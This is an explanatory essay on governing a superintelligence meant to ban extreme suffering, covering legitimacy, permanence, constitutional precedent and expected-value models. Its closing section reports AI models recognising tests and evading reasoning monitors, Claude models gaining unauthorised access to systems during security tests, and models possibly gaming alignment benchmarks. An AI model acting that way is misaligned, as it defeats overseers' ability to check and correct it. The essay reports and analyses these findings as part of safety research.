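The developer of the first superintelligence could write the protection into the superintelligence's goals before any parliament had debated it. At first this would bind only the people who used that developer's systems, but if the superintelligence became dominant, it would bind everyone, and almost no one would have had a say. Customers who accept a company's terms of service have not agreed to a permanent law. A developer could earn some legitimacy by publishing the terms of the protection and promising not to make them permanent without outside approval.

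A single government already has courts, inspectors and an army, so it could start enforcing a ban in its own territory without waiting for superintelligence. Winning an election gives it a right to bind its own citizens but not foreigners, and even the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's people. Voters who chose it for its policies on taxes and health care have also hardly authorized it to decide what may happen around other stars in a million years. A referendum on the ban would give it a clearer mandate, but still only from its own citizens.

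A coalition of states could bind its members by treaty. If the members controlled the supply of advanced chips, they could also pressure other countries. People in those countries would have no vote, and neither would many people inside the coalition, because undemocratic governments would sign on their behalf. A larger coalition has a better claim to bind the world, but each new member can insist on removing a clause it dislikes.

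Broad membership hasn't helped animals so far. Stewart and Ronen Bar reviewed intergovernmental frameworks for governing AI and found that they systematically leave out animals' interests, as Stewart describes in *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*. The few frameworks that mention animals mostly treat them as resources for people or as parts of an ecosystem.

A worldwide democratic process, such as a global referendum, would have the best claim to speak for people alive today, but it would need states or AI systems to carry out its decision. It would also leave out almost everyone affected. If a single star can support 10²⁵ minds, the minds that might one day live around it would outnumber eight billion voters by about a quadrillion to one.

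The remaining candidate is the AI itself, reasoning from human values. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Tomasik thinks this could help victims, because the AI would consider every argument moral philosophers have made, and people could briefly experience extreme suffering, under controlled conditions, before judging how bad it is. A superintelligence could then impose the result wherever it could reach.

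But somebody would first have to choose whose values the AI started from and what counted as thinking more clearly. If it started only from human values, animals would matter only as much as these better-informed humans cared about them. Tomasik also warns that people might still disagree after reflection, and he doubts the future will be decided this way, because power has usually gone to whoever was best at taking it. Even if people would agree under ideal conditions, they haven't actually agreed, so they would have good reason to demand a chance to read the AI's proposal and reject it.

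### Who could decide in late 2026?

At present, a few companies and the US government are best placed to decide. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public describes control split between its co-founders and a trust. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders will together hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. The trust, intended to have five independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Formal powers like these can fail under pressure. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but investors and staff forced his return five days later.

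Governments can't yet choose a model's values, but the US government can influence who gets to use it. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a "voluntary" system for reviewing unreleased models. Within weeks, the government had used it to shape the release of two of the most powerful models, Reddy reports in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly completed the detailed rules in August but didn't publish them, the Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The order is about security and calls for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, so officials could hold back a model that was good at hacking without considering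 whether it might create minds that suffer.

### How a blind spot becomes permanent

The main danger is that the people who set the terms will overlook some victims, and that the protection will then exclude those victims forever. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), posted online by jonleighton and david-veldran, argues that AI safety researchers have neglected this danger. It warns that an AI that people no longer control, but that faithfully follows the values they have now, would risk "preserving and amplifying our present moral blind spots." Such an AI might expand factory farming, spread wild-animal suffering or create suffering digital minds as a by-product of other work.

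Farmed animals are a good test, because most countries already have laws against cruelty to animals. Some US states exempt whatever farmers commonly do, so a cruel practice gains legal protection as it becomes more common. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* gives the example of Nebraska's livestock law, under which neglecting an animal is illegal unless the practice is "commonly accepted."

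A ban on suffering in digital minds could fail in the same way. Suppose the people who write it sincerely want to prevent torture but exempt "normal commercial use" because companies already depend on digital workers. The ban would stop a lone sadist but permit suffering in a trillion worker programs, and a perfectly loyal enforcer would protect the companies running them.

Some compassionate people among those who set the terms may not be enough. Stewart imagines a small group using AI to take over the world. Some members care about animals, but most don't make them a priority, so the pets of the wealthy live well while AI makes factory farming even more intensive. In another scenario, an AI with ordinary human attitudes takes control and values the beauty of nature above helping the individual animals in it.

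*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* recommends keeping AI under responsible human control and basing international cooperation on compassionate values. Human control would leave room for people to notice their mistakes, but it wouldn't guarantee that they do. Humans have had full control of farming for thousands of years, and farmed animals still suffer. Whether a permanent protection should leave room for people to notice mistakes is a question for later.

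### What would people vote to protect?

In a poll reported by Faunalytics, 82 to 85 percent of Americans opposed close confinement and the killing of male chicks when these common farming practices were described to them. Support for a ban on factory farming is lower, at 56 percent in the United Kingdom and 45 percent in the United States, according to Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US*.

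These numbers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* examined the surprising earlier result that about four in ten Americans would ban slaughterhouses. Respondents to its two surveys in 2022 received an explanation of what a slaughterhouse is and an argument for and against a ban. Some also had to explain their answer.

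| How researchers asked about banning slaughterhouses | US sample | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a bare statement to agree or disagree with | Several surveys, 2017–2021 | 39–43% |
| With a definition and arguments | 350 | 20.4% |
| With a definition, arguments and a request for reasons | 350 | 7.9% |
| The same, in a larger survey | 2,698 | 15.7% |

The two small groups have wide margins of error, but the larger survey confirms that support is far below 40 percent. In a 2017 Sentience Institute survey of 1,094 adults, 47 percent of those with an opinion supported a slaughterhouse ban, yet 97 percent agreed that eating meat is a personal choice. Some of the earlier supporters seem to have misunderstood the question. When researchers told them that they couldn't eat meat without slaughterhouses, 27 percent admitted that they hadn't known what they were agreeing to.

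However, people don't always vote the way they shop. Rethink Priorities cites research on cage-free eggs showing that many people vote to ban a product they buy. That is some reason to hope that a vote on the terms would protect animals better than people's diets suggest.

Surveys about digital minds have a similar problem with wording. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), a survey company questioned 1,099 US adults in late 2024. Among those with an opinion, 66 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 percent in 2021. The figure was 57 percent among 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website many researchers use to find participants.

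Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found much less support. They surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Each person saw half of a set of statements about what developers and governments should do.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree / disagree | AI researchers: agree / disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% / 31% | 17% / 59% |
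| Governments should ban it | 31% / 41% | not given / 66% |

Those who might build such minds are therefore much less willing than the public to rule them out, which is a reason not to leave the terms to developers. But Dreksler and colleagues also found that 59 percent of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, so many people may want a ban for their own safety rather than out of concern for the minds it would prevent.

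When asked directly, both groups were divided over whether such an AI's welfare deserves protection for its own sake. Support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to that for protecting businesses. Caviola and Saad asked their participants to predict what share of citizens would favor basic protection from harm for digital minds. The median answer among the 50 who responded was half, though predictions varied widely. Some expected sympathy to grow as people talked with AIs that seemed to have feelings, or as people became richer and could afford to be generous.

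Dreksler and colleagues asked the public and researchers how confident they would have to be that an AI had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67 percent for the public and 65 percent for researchers. An enforcer of the ban that adopted this standard would give no weight to a program with an even chance of being conscious. It would let someone run a trillion copies of that program, despite a 50 percent risk of astronomical suffering.

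A democratic process might produce a protection that covers the wrong minds, or one that applies only after the evidence is strong. A small group of experts might do better, but only if it happened to be the right group, and few people outside it would have reason to trust it.

### Speaking for those who can't

Most of the beings the ban would protect can't help write it. Animals such as pigs can show that they are in pain but can't assess the proposed terms. The digital minds of the next century don't exist yet, and the terms may determine whether they ever do. Those that can talk could complain or leave once they existed, but the terms would already be in force.

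Somebody would have to represent beings such as animals and digital minds, as guardians represent young children. Unlike a child, who may grow up and hold a bad guardian to account, a pig or a subroutine that seems unconscious never will. The table compares four arrangements. The first and third could serve as models for a protection, though nobody designed them to protect digital minds.

| Arrangement | Example | Power on behalf of the voiceless | Main weakness |
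| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A general duty on officials | Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union | Officials must pay "full regard" to animal welfare when making policy, including on technology | No one has the job of speaking for the animals |
| Reserved seats | Stewart's proposal for animal representatives on the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI | They can argue and advise | The other members can ignore them |
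| A trust that appoints leaders | Anthropic's trust, with a duty to nonhuman minds in place of its present purpose | Trustees choose most of the board | The protected minds can't remove a bad trustee |
| An AI advocate | None yet | It could study and argue for trillions of minds | It may share its makers' mistakes about what can suffer |

Factory farming is legal throughout the European Union despite Article 13, which shows how little a general duty can achieve. Stewart would strengthen that duty by amending the EU's AI Act to require assessments of risks to animals and to ban AI systems that directly make animals suffer. Serbia appears to be the only country whose AI guidelines mention concern for animals' well-being, though only vaguely.

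Reserved seats would make the victims harder to forget, but no number of votes for their representatives would be fair. If every future mind counted equally, the representatives would outvote all living humans on everything. A limited veto might work better. If only approved kinds of mind could be created, for example, approving a new kind would require the consent of trustees for those minds. The trustees could block that approval but would have no power over other matters, such as taxes or war. If they blocked a kind of mind by mistake, those minds would never exist and so couldn't suffer from the error.

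The protections could still prevent a great many happy lives, and trustees would disagree about how much that matters. Suppose a mind of a new design would have a 99 percent chance of a wonderful life and a 1 percent chance of a terrible one. A trustee who accepts the Asymmetry, on which creating a happy life is at best neutral, would refuse consent, while a classical utilitarian might give it. Nobody can ask the minds, so the choice of trustee largely decides the case. Companies that wanted to sell the new minds would have a strong interest in choosing the trustee, which is a good reason not to let them.

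### Why settlers might agree to a ban

Agreement among people with different values would make all of these arrangements easier to defend. A rule against extreme suffering is the natural candidate for such agreement, since most moral views condemn extreme suffering. DiGiovanni lists promoting norms against risking large-scale suffering as one broad way to reduce s-risks.

Self-interest is a further reason to agree. In Tomasik's bargain, people who want less suffering accept space colonization in return for safeguards. This makes sense for them because they have only a tiny chance of stopping colonization outright.

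A simple model shows when both sides gain. Let *p* be the chance that opponents could block colonization completely. Suppose the safeguards would cost settlers a share *c* of what they hope to achieve and remove a share *s* of the suffering. Leaving aside the cost of the conflict itself, settlers gain from the bargain if *c* is less than *p*, and those who want less suffering gain if *s* is greater than *p*. So a bargain is possible when

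*c* < *p* < *s*.

If *p* is 2 percent, *c* is 1 percent and *s* is 90 percent, settlers can expect 99 percent of what they want instead of 98 percent. Expected suffering falls from 98 percent to 10 percent of what colonization without safeguards would cause. Settlers who also dislike torture might accept a somewhat higher *c*.

The model also shows that those who want less suffering are in a weak position. Because they have so little chance of blocking colonization, they can ask only for safeguards that require settlers to give up very little. The victims cannot block anything, so their interests count only if someone more powerful takes them up. Tomasik worries that concern for the powerless may therefore disappear unless strong and stable social pressures maintain it.

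Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they both cooperate. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies never exploited first. Tomasik recommends that people concerned about suffering likewise start by cooperating and stop for a while only if settlers ignore their concerns. A hostile campaign could also make others despise them and oppose their cause.

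That advice suits ordinary politics, where the two sides meet again and again, better than it suits a single departure for the stars. Once the settlers had left, their former opponents would have nothing to withhold from them, so the settlers could drop the safeguards. Locking in a protection before departure would solve this, because neither side would have to rely on the other's future goodwill.

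### Two hard cases

Some people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and a few might want the worst criminals to suffer for an extremely long time. They could support a ban on torturing innocent minds but reject one that also covered punishment. The United Nations' 1984 convention against torture contains a similar compromise. It applies to pain that officials inflict or permit, but excludes pain that arises only from lawful punishment.

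Copying that exception would leave a large gap. A court could sentence a digital copy of a criminal and run it a million times faster than a brain, so that it served a million years in one calendar year, or punish a million copies at once. Strict limits on severity, length and copying would close most of the gap, and many supporters of harsh punishment could accept them, since they usually think a punishment should be in proportion to the crime. Anyone who thought some crimes deserved endless torment would refuse. Whoever wrote the protection would then have to overrule them, and couldn't claim that everyone had agreed.

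People who value wild nature as it is pose a different problem. A ban on all severe suffering might require a protective superintelligence to stop lions from eating zebras. Many conservationists would see this as destroying what they most want to protect. In the model, *c* would be far too high for them.

They would lose much less from a ban on creating new wild animals, whether on other planets or in computer simulations. The superintelligence could then leave Earth's ecosystems alone. The ban would still prevent the largest risks, because an s-risk involves far more suffering than Earth has ever contained. But the exemption has to be limited to Earth's existing ecosystems. If it covered "natural processes" in general, someone could fill a star system with simulated savannas and claim that they were exempt.

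Even this compromise has two kinds of opponents. Those who want to seed lifeless planets would lose nearly everything they hope for. Pearce, who wants to end suffering in the wild, would have to accept that a superintelligence built to protect against suffering would do nothing for the wild animals already here.

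## Should the protection be permanent or open to revision?

A protection that later people can repeal is no guarantee, because somebody will probably repeal it eventually. But making it impossible to repeal would also lock in any mistakes its makers wrote into it.

Suppose a law against severe suffering has a 0.1 percent chance of repeal each year. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose the law can never be repealed or amended, but there is a 5 percent chance that its makers overlooked some class of minds that suffer. The law will last, but if they did overlook such a class, those minds will never have any protection.

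Permanence is slightly better on these numbers. If a repealable law lasts 1,000 years on average and people take 50 years to bring it back, everyone is unprotected for just under 5 percent of the time. The permanent law exposes the overlooked class to about the same average risk and exposes nobody else. But its makers have to get more than one question right, and if there are five independent questions, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 23 percent.

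A repeal might also be permanent, because whoever repealed the law could use the same methods to lock in permission to cause suffering. If one repeal in 20 were permanent, the chance of a permanent repeal within 10,000 years would be nearly 40 percent. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. Leaving the law open to revision may therefore just let someone else make the permanent decision later.

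### How long entrenched rules have lasted

Germany's *Basic Law*, its constitution since 1949, entrenches a few principles, including human dignity and democracy. Parliament can amend most of the constitution with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but Article 79(3) rules out amendments that affect these principles. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* describes this "eternity clause" as a response to the way liberal democracies had eroded or collapsed.

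Even this clause may not be permanent. The court holds that no organ of the state can change the protected principles, but it leaves open whether the German people would still be bound by them if they freely adopted a new constitution.

The same judgment limits the powers Germany may transfer to the European Union. The Union may not decide how far its own powers extend, and any transfer must in principle be revocable. A permanent protective superintelligence would fail the second requirement because nobody could take its power back. It would probably fail the first too, because by ruling on which new programs contain minds, it would largely decide how far its own authority reached.

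Most constitutions don't last long. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789, of which 518 had been replaced and 82 suspended. They estimate that half end by age 18 and only 19 percent reach 50. If half end by 18, the risk in those early years is nearly 4 percent a year, so the 0.1 percent in the example above is optimistic. Sweden kept one constitution for 165 years but replaced it in 1974.

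Rigid constitutions don't last as long as flexible ones. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is fairly easy to amend has a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that is fairly hard to amend. They think this is because a ruler who wants more power will throw out a constitution that is too difficult to amend. For example, Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from being reelected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* likewise warns that people will have to replace a constitution that can't adjust to the times.

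This finding is about the survival of whole constitutions, so it is less encouraging for a flexible ban than it seems. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got their countries' constitutions amended so that they could run again. Those constitutions survived without their original term limits. A ban on suffering could likewise be amended out of a constitution that lasted for centuries.

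### Binding people who come later

Even if a rule could last, later generations might object to living under it. Jefferson, in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, argues that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. He used a mortality table to work out how long a law could bind. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, so he concluded that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right." (By coincidence, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, finds that only half of constitutions live more than 19 years.)

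Jefferson didn't think a power of repeal was enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a majority from using it. Madison replied five months later, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the same obstacles could keep a majority from renewing a good law. He also argued that some obligations, such as a debt a country takes on to repel an invasion, should pass to later generations because those generations benefit. He thought people who don't object to the laws they inherit tacitly consent to them.

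Jefferson's argument is about people's right to manage their own land and govern themselves. It doesn't give anyone a right to torture others, and a ban on torture would benefit potential victims much as Madison's war debt would benefit future citizens. Jefferson's argument is stronger against the burdens the ban would place on innocent people, such as inspections of their computers. Madison's appeal to tacit consent doesn't help justify those burdens if the ban is permanent, because silence is little evidence of consent when objecting can't change anything.

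Jefferson's formula also depends on people dying, because he thought a law expired when most of the adults alive at its adoption were dead. If nobody aged, a law could remain valid by this standard for a million years, even if newer citizens outnumbered its makers a billion to one.

Defenders of binding rules often compare them to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast while the Sirens sang. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the political theorist Jon Elster, quotes Spinoza's version of this comparison. Spinoza also mentions the Persian kings, who couldn't repeal their own laws, and cites the Book of Daniel. That story is an unfortunate example for defenders of binding rules, because courtiers trick King Darius into outlawing prayer to anyone but himself, and he then has to throw Daniel to the lions despite wanting to save him.

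Elster had earlier treated constitutions as a form of self-binding, but in *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) he finds more truth in the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that political actors always try to tie other people's hands and never their own. He notes that Ulysses put wax in his rowers' ears as well as having himself tied to the mast.

Voters who hate cruelty today might support a ban on suffering partly to bind themselves, because they worry that they will tolerate cruelty once miserable digital workers are making them rich. But nearly everyone the ban affected would have had no part in choosing it. A permanent ban would also differ from the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, which his crew untied once the ship had passed the Sirens.

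### When nobody can overthrow the enforcer

*Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, examines what makes constitutional commitments binding. The usual answer is institutions such as courts and the separation of powers. But powerful people can override institutions too, so the article asks why institutions should be any more stable than the commitments they protect.

A loyal AI enforcer would be a new way to make the protection permanent. If the AI were dominant and its values didn't drift, the protection would stay in force no matter how many people came to oppose it.

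Human experience is a poor guide here because the same weaknesses have brought down both good and bad constitutions. If Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, which forbids certain amendments, turned out to be a mistake, Germans could adopt a new constitution or, in the worst case, revolt. People living under a permanent AI enforcer could do neither.

Rigid constitutions don't last as long as flexible ones because rulers who can't easily amend them can throw them out instead. If nobody could throw out a rigid ban, it would last at least as long as a flexible one, so its makers would have less reason to allow amendments. They might need another way for people to correct mistakes without making the protection easy to remove.

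### Protections that people can widen but not narrow

If the greatest danger is overlooking some victims, the obvious solution is to let people extend the protection to more minds but never withdraw it from any. For example, once a legislature had protected simulated insects, no later legislature could reverse that decision. An omission would last only until enough people noticed it and cared.

Anyone who wants to ban too much could abuse this rule. A company might put a rival out of business permanently by convincing legislators that the rival's digital workers were suffering. A faction opposed to all digital minds would need to win only once to ban them permanently.

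Well-meant additions could also cause harm. Suppose researchers test painkillers on a million simulated nervous systems, and a new theory implies a 10 percent chance that these simulations suffer. The legislature bans the tests. A century later, scientists prove that the simulations felt nothing, and that the research would have led to a drug that could spare a billion patients years of agony. Under a widen-only rule, the ban has to stay, so patients go on suffering without the drug.

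The rule works mechanically only if "wider" means forbidding more kinds of program, and a ban that is wider in this sense can cause more suffering. A reformer might argue that lifting the ban should count as widening the protection because it would reduce suffering. But then somebody would have to judge which permissions reduce suffering overall, and anyone who wanted to weaken the protection would make the same argument.

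Such mistakes would also accumulate. If a legislature has a 2 percent chance per century of making a harmful addition, the chance of at least one in 10,000 years is 87 percent, and nobody could ever repeal that addition.

One remedy is for each new ban to take effect immediately but lapse after 50 years unless a second vote confirms it. If the second vote also had a 2 percent chance of error, independent of the first, the chance of a permanent harmful ban in 10,000 years would fall to about 4 percent. The errors wouldn't be independent if both legislatures relied on the same theory of consciousness, but scientists would have 50 years to test that theory before the second vote.

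The widen-only rule should also apply only to the list of protected minds, not to the enforcer's duties. If a legislature expanded a ban on causing severe suffering into a duty to prevent it, the enforcer might have to redesign every ecosystem, and the surest way to comply would be to leave no one alive who could suffer.

### A narrow permanent core

Under the German model, only a few rules would be permanent and everything else would stay open to revision. These rules might forbid only prolonged, extreme agony in minds very similar to those of humans or other mammals. Ordinary laws could protect everyone else.

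A core this small is a much better candidate for permanence than a detailed code, because its makers have fewer questions to get wrong. It is hard to imagine a discovery that would make people regret a ban on spending years torturing an accurate copy of a human brain. If such copies turned out to feel nothing, the ban would have been unnecessary but probably not very harmful.

The core protections are weakest for unfamiliar minds, which people are most likely to overlook. A legislature could protect these minds by ordinary law, but a later legislature could repeal it. If the core protections forbade something that later proved necessary, ordinary law couldn't override them.

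People who wanted to change the core would focus on reinterpreting it. They might argue that a certain kind of agony wasn't "extreme," or that a modified brain was no longer similar enough to a human one. The German Federal Constitutional Court protects its country's fundamental principles "in their principal quality," which leaves judges to decide how much detail to protect. Elkins and colleagues count courts' power to reinterpret a constitution as a source of flexibility, which they find helps constitutions survive. If the judge were an AI, whoever chose its training or briefed it on a case would have the best opportunity to change the rule without amending it.

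### Change only by voting or moral reflection

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The enforcer would then protect both the ban and the procedure for changing it. It would stop a coup or a forged election, but it would comply if a real vote changed the ban.

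If the ban could be repealed by vote, someone able to copy digital minds freely might win by creating a trillion supporters overnight. Denying digital minds the vote would prevent this, but it would also exclude many of those the ban is supposed to protect. Even without manufactured voters, a majority could repeal the ban because it profited from suffering. Requiring a large majority in several votes, decades apart, would make a hasty repeal less likely. But it would also delay corrections, and no voting rule can correct a blind spot that nearly all the voters share.

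Moral reflection might correct such a blind spot if people or AI systems reasoned carefully and heard arguments from all sides. But whoever chose the participants and the arguments they heard could steer the result.

How much to trust reflection depends partly on whether it tends to lead to the same conclusions from different starting values. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that institutions with very different values might end up behaving similarly if they pursued philosophy far enough. That could happen if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. Reflection could then correct even serious mistakes in the original terms. Without such convergence, reflection can't be relied on to correct a bad starting point. It might also lead to the conclusion that enough happiness justifies torture, which people with suffering-focused views would consider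 a failure of the guarantee.

A more modest option is to make only the possibility of revision permanent. An enforcer could let voters repeal the ban on suffering but never let them make the repeal permanent. This would remove the nearly 40 percent risk in the earlier example. There would still be periods without protection, and nobody could undo what happened during them. The public would also need a way to check that the enforcer would accept the result of a vote, because the same technology could support a complete lock-in.

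### Temporary commitments

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorize them. He finds this especially compelling where nobody yet has the wisdom to decide correctly. His examples are AI rights and the use of resources in space, and a ban on suffering minds would involve both.

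He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, so temporary terms might also make it easier to form a coalition against suffering.

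An expiry date can also limit the harm if people entrench something terrible. The US Constitution prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Congress passed a ban in 1807, and it took effect on January 1, 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

Madison's objection is hard to answer here. If the ban expired unless a vote renewed it, a minority able to block that vote could end the ban. In a single day without protection, a mind running a million times faster than a human brain could experience more than 2,700 years of torture. A safer arrangement would keep the old ban in force until a vote replaced it, but that is close to the power of repeal that Jefferson considered inadequate.

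Measuring the term in years is also a problem, because digital minds running at a million times human speed would live through 20 years in about ten minutes. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. That would better reflect how much thinking had taken place, but someone with enough computers could run meaningless calculations to make the law expire early.

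Expiry dates can't undo anything irreversible that happens during the term. They also work badly over long distances. A settlement 100 light-years away wouldn't hear that Earth had renewed a ban until a century after the vote. If its enforcer stopped when the term ended, the inhabitants would be unprotected while they waited. If the enforcer continued until it was told to stop, anyone who could block messages from Earth could keep an outdated ban in force.

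### Reflecting before deciding

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a "long reflection." Humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future to aim for. It would make no permanent decision about suffering until it had thought the question through.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how such a period might end in lock-in without any single decisive choice. A society or a small ruling group could extend its stability step by step as it became more certain of its values. Whoever kept order during the reflection could exclude people who disagreed, announce a conclusion too early, or never allow one.

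Humanity would lose little territory by waiting, because the reachable universe shrinks slowly. But a later decision could not help minds that had already suffered, so a provisional ban would have to be in place from the start of the deliberation. Someone would also have to stop settlers from leaving for other stars, because those who left early could travel too far away for humanity to enforce its final decision on them. Postponing the decision would therefore require an enforcer almost as powerful as the one whose terms were still under debate.

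## Does the prospect of protection answer the case for never building superintelligence?

Suppose the only aim is to have less suffering. Let *p* be the chance that a protective superintelligence works as intended. Let *G* be the suffering to expect if it does, *B* the suffering to expect if it fails, and *F* the suffering to expect if people permanently forgo superintelligence. Building one reduces expected suffering only if

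*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *B* < *F*.

Suppose *G* is 0, so that a success ends all suffering, and *F* is 1, so that the other amounts are multiples of the suffering that forgoing superintelligence would leave. Then *p* must exceed 1 − 1/*B*. If failure is 10 times as bad as forgoing, *p* must exceed 90 percent, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, *p* must exceed 99.9 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has good estimates of any of the four terms.

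The chance of success, *p*, doesn't matter in two cases. If even a failed protector would leave less suffering than never building superintelligence, building is better whatever the value of *p*. If success and failure would both leave more suffering than never building it, no value of *p* is high enough to make building better.

### What success and failure would contain

Setting *G* to zero is generous. A protected civilization spread over many stars might contain a trillion times as many minds as Earth does. For its total suffering to be lower than Earth's, the average mind would have to suffer less than a trillionth as much as the average mind here. A protector could keep the total that low by keeping civilization small or by allowing only minds that can't suffer, but both options rule out the galaxy full of ordinary human lives that some people hope for.

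*B* is an average over very different failures. Suppose 90 percent of failures are indifferent AIs that kill everyone and leave half as much suffering as forgoing superintelligence would. Another 9.9 percent leave 10 times as much suffering as forgoing it, and the last 0.1 percent, which are near misses and threats that somebody carries out, leave 100,000 times as much. *B* is then about 101, so *p* must exceed 99 percent. Without that last group, *p* would only have to exceed 31 percent.

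So the answer can depend almost entirely on the rarest failures, which are also the hardest to estimate. Making those failures less extreme could therefore help as much as making success more likely. Gloor's fail-safe measures, such as a harmless backup goal, are meant to make failures less extreme.

### How far can anyone verify alignment today?

A protector works only if it is aligned, its makers choose the right terms, it can enforce them, and it lasts. If each of these four conditions independently has a 97 percent chance of holding, *p* is only about 89 percent. Confidence in alignment therefore has to be well above the *p* that the inequality requires.

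The evidence on present systems falls far short of that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up across many situations. It also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they get larger.

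METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

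That reason for reassurance can't apply to a protective superintelligence. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its safety is almost no evidence that a system able to defeat every army on Earth would be safe.

Testing also gets harder as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers can't test a model in every situation it might meet, so they have to rely on samples. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and test environments that fooled one generation may be obvious to the next. Tests can overstate misbehavior as well as understate it. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was somewhat useful for comparing models but a poor guide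 to how often any one of them would misbehave.

OpenAI's newer system card, as thezvi quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings suggest that some of today's methods will become less informative just as *p* starts to matter.

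Developers can also overlook incidents that have already happened. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts of tests with internet access, and the company found a fourth incident only after it came across them while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring about this kind of incident, which leaves visible traces such as web addresses, but less so about hidden goals, which might leave none.

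Researchers' opinions match this evidence fairly well. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment benchmark has merely learned in training to game it.

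Engineers can't close the gap by trial and error with real superintelligences, because a failed trial might be irreversible. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 10 percent of protectors fail, they would need 29 independent successes and no failures. To show that fewer than 0.1 percent fail, they would need about 3,000. Their confidence would have to come from theory, from tools for reading an AI's goals, or from tests on weaker systems that may not resemble the final one.

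Nobody could now justify claiming that *p* is above 90 percent, let alone 99.9, though nothing here shows that *p* is low.

### What happens if nobody builds it?

*F* includes all the suffering that would continue on Earth without superintelligence, such as suffering from disease, factory farming and the early deaths of most wild animals. People might still cure many diseases and end factory farming, but this would take longer, and they would probably do little for wild animals.

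For people who care most about suffering, ending the suffering on Earth matters much less than preventing astronomical suffering. Gloor imagines that 10 percent of possible futures continue as things are now, with all suffering confined to Earth, and that another 10 percent contain astronomical suffering. Shifting one percentage point from the astronomical futures to the Earth-bound ones would prevent far more suffering than turning every Earth-bound future into a paradise.

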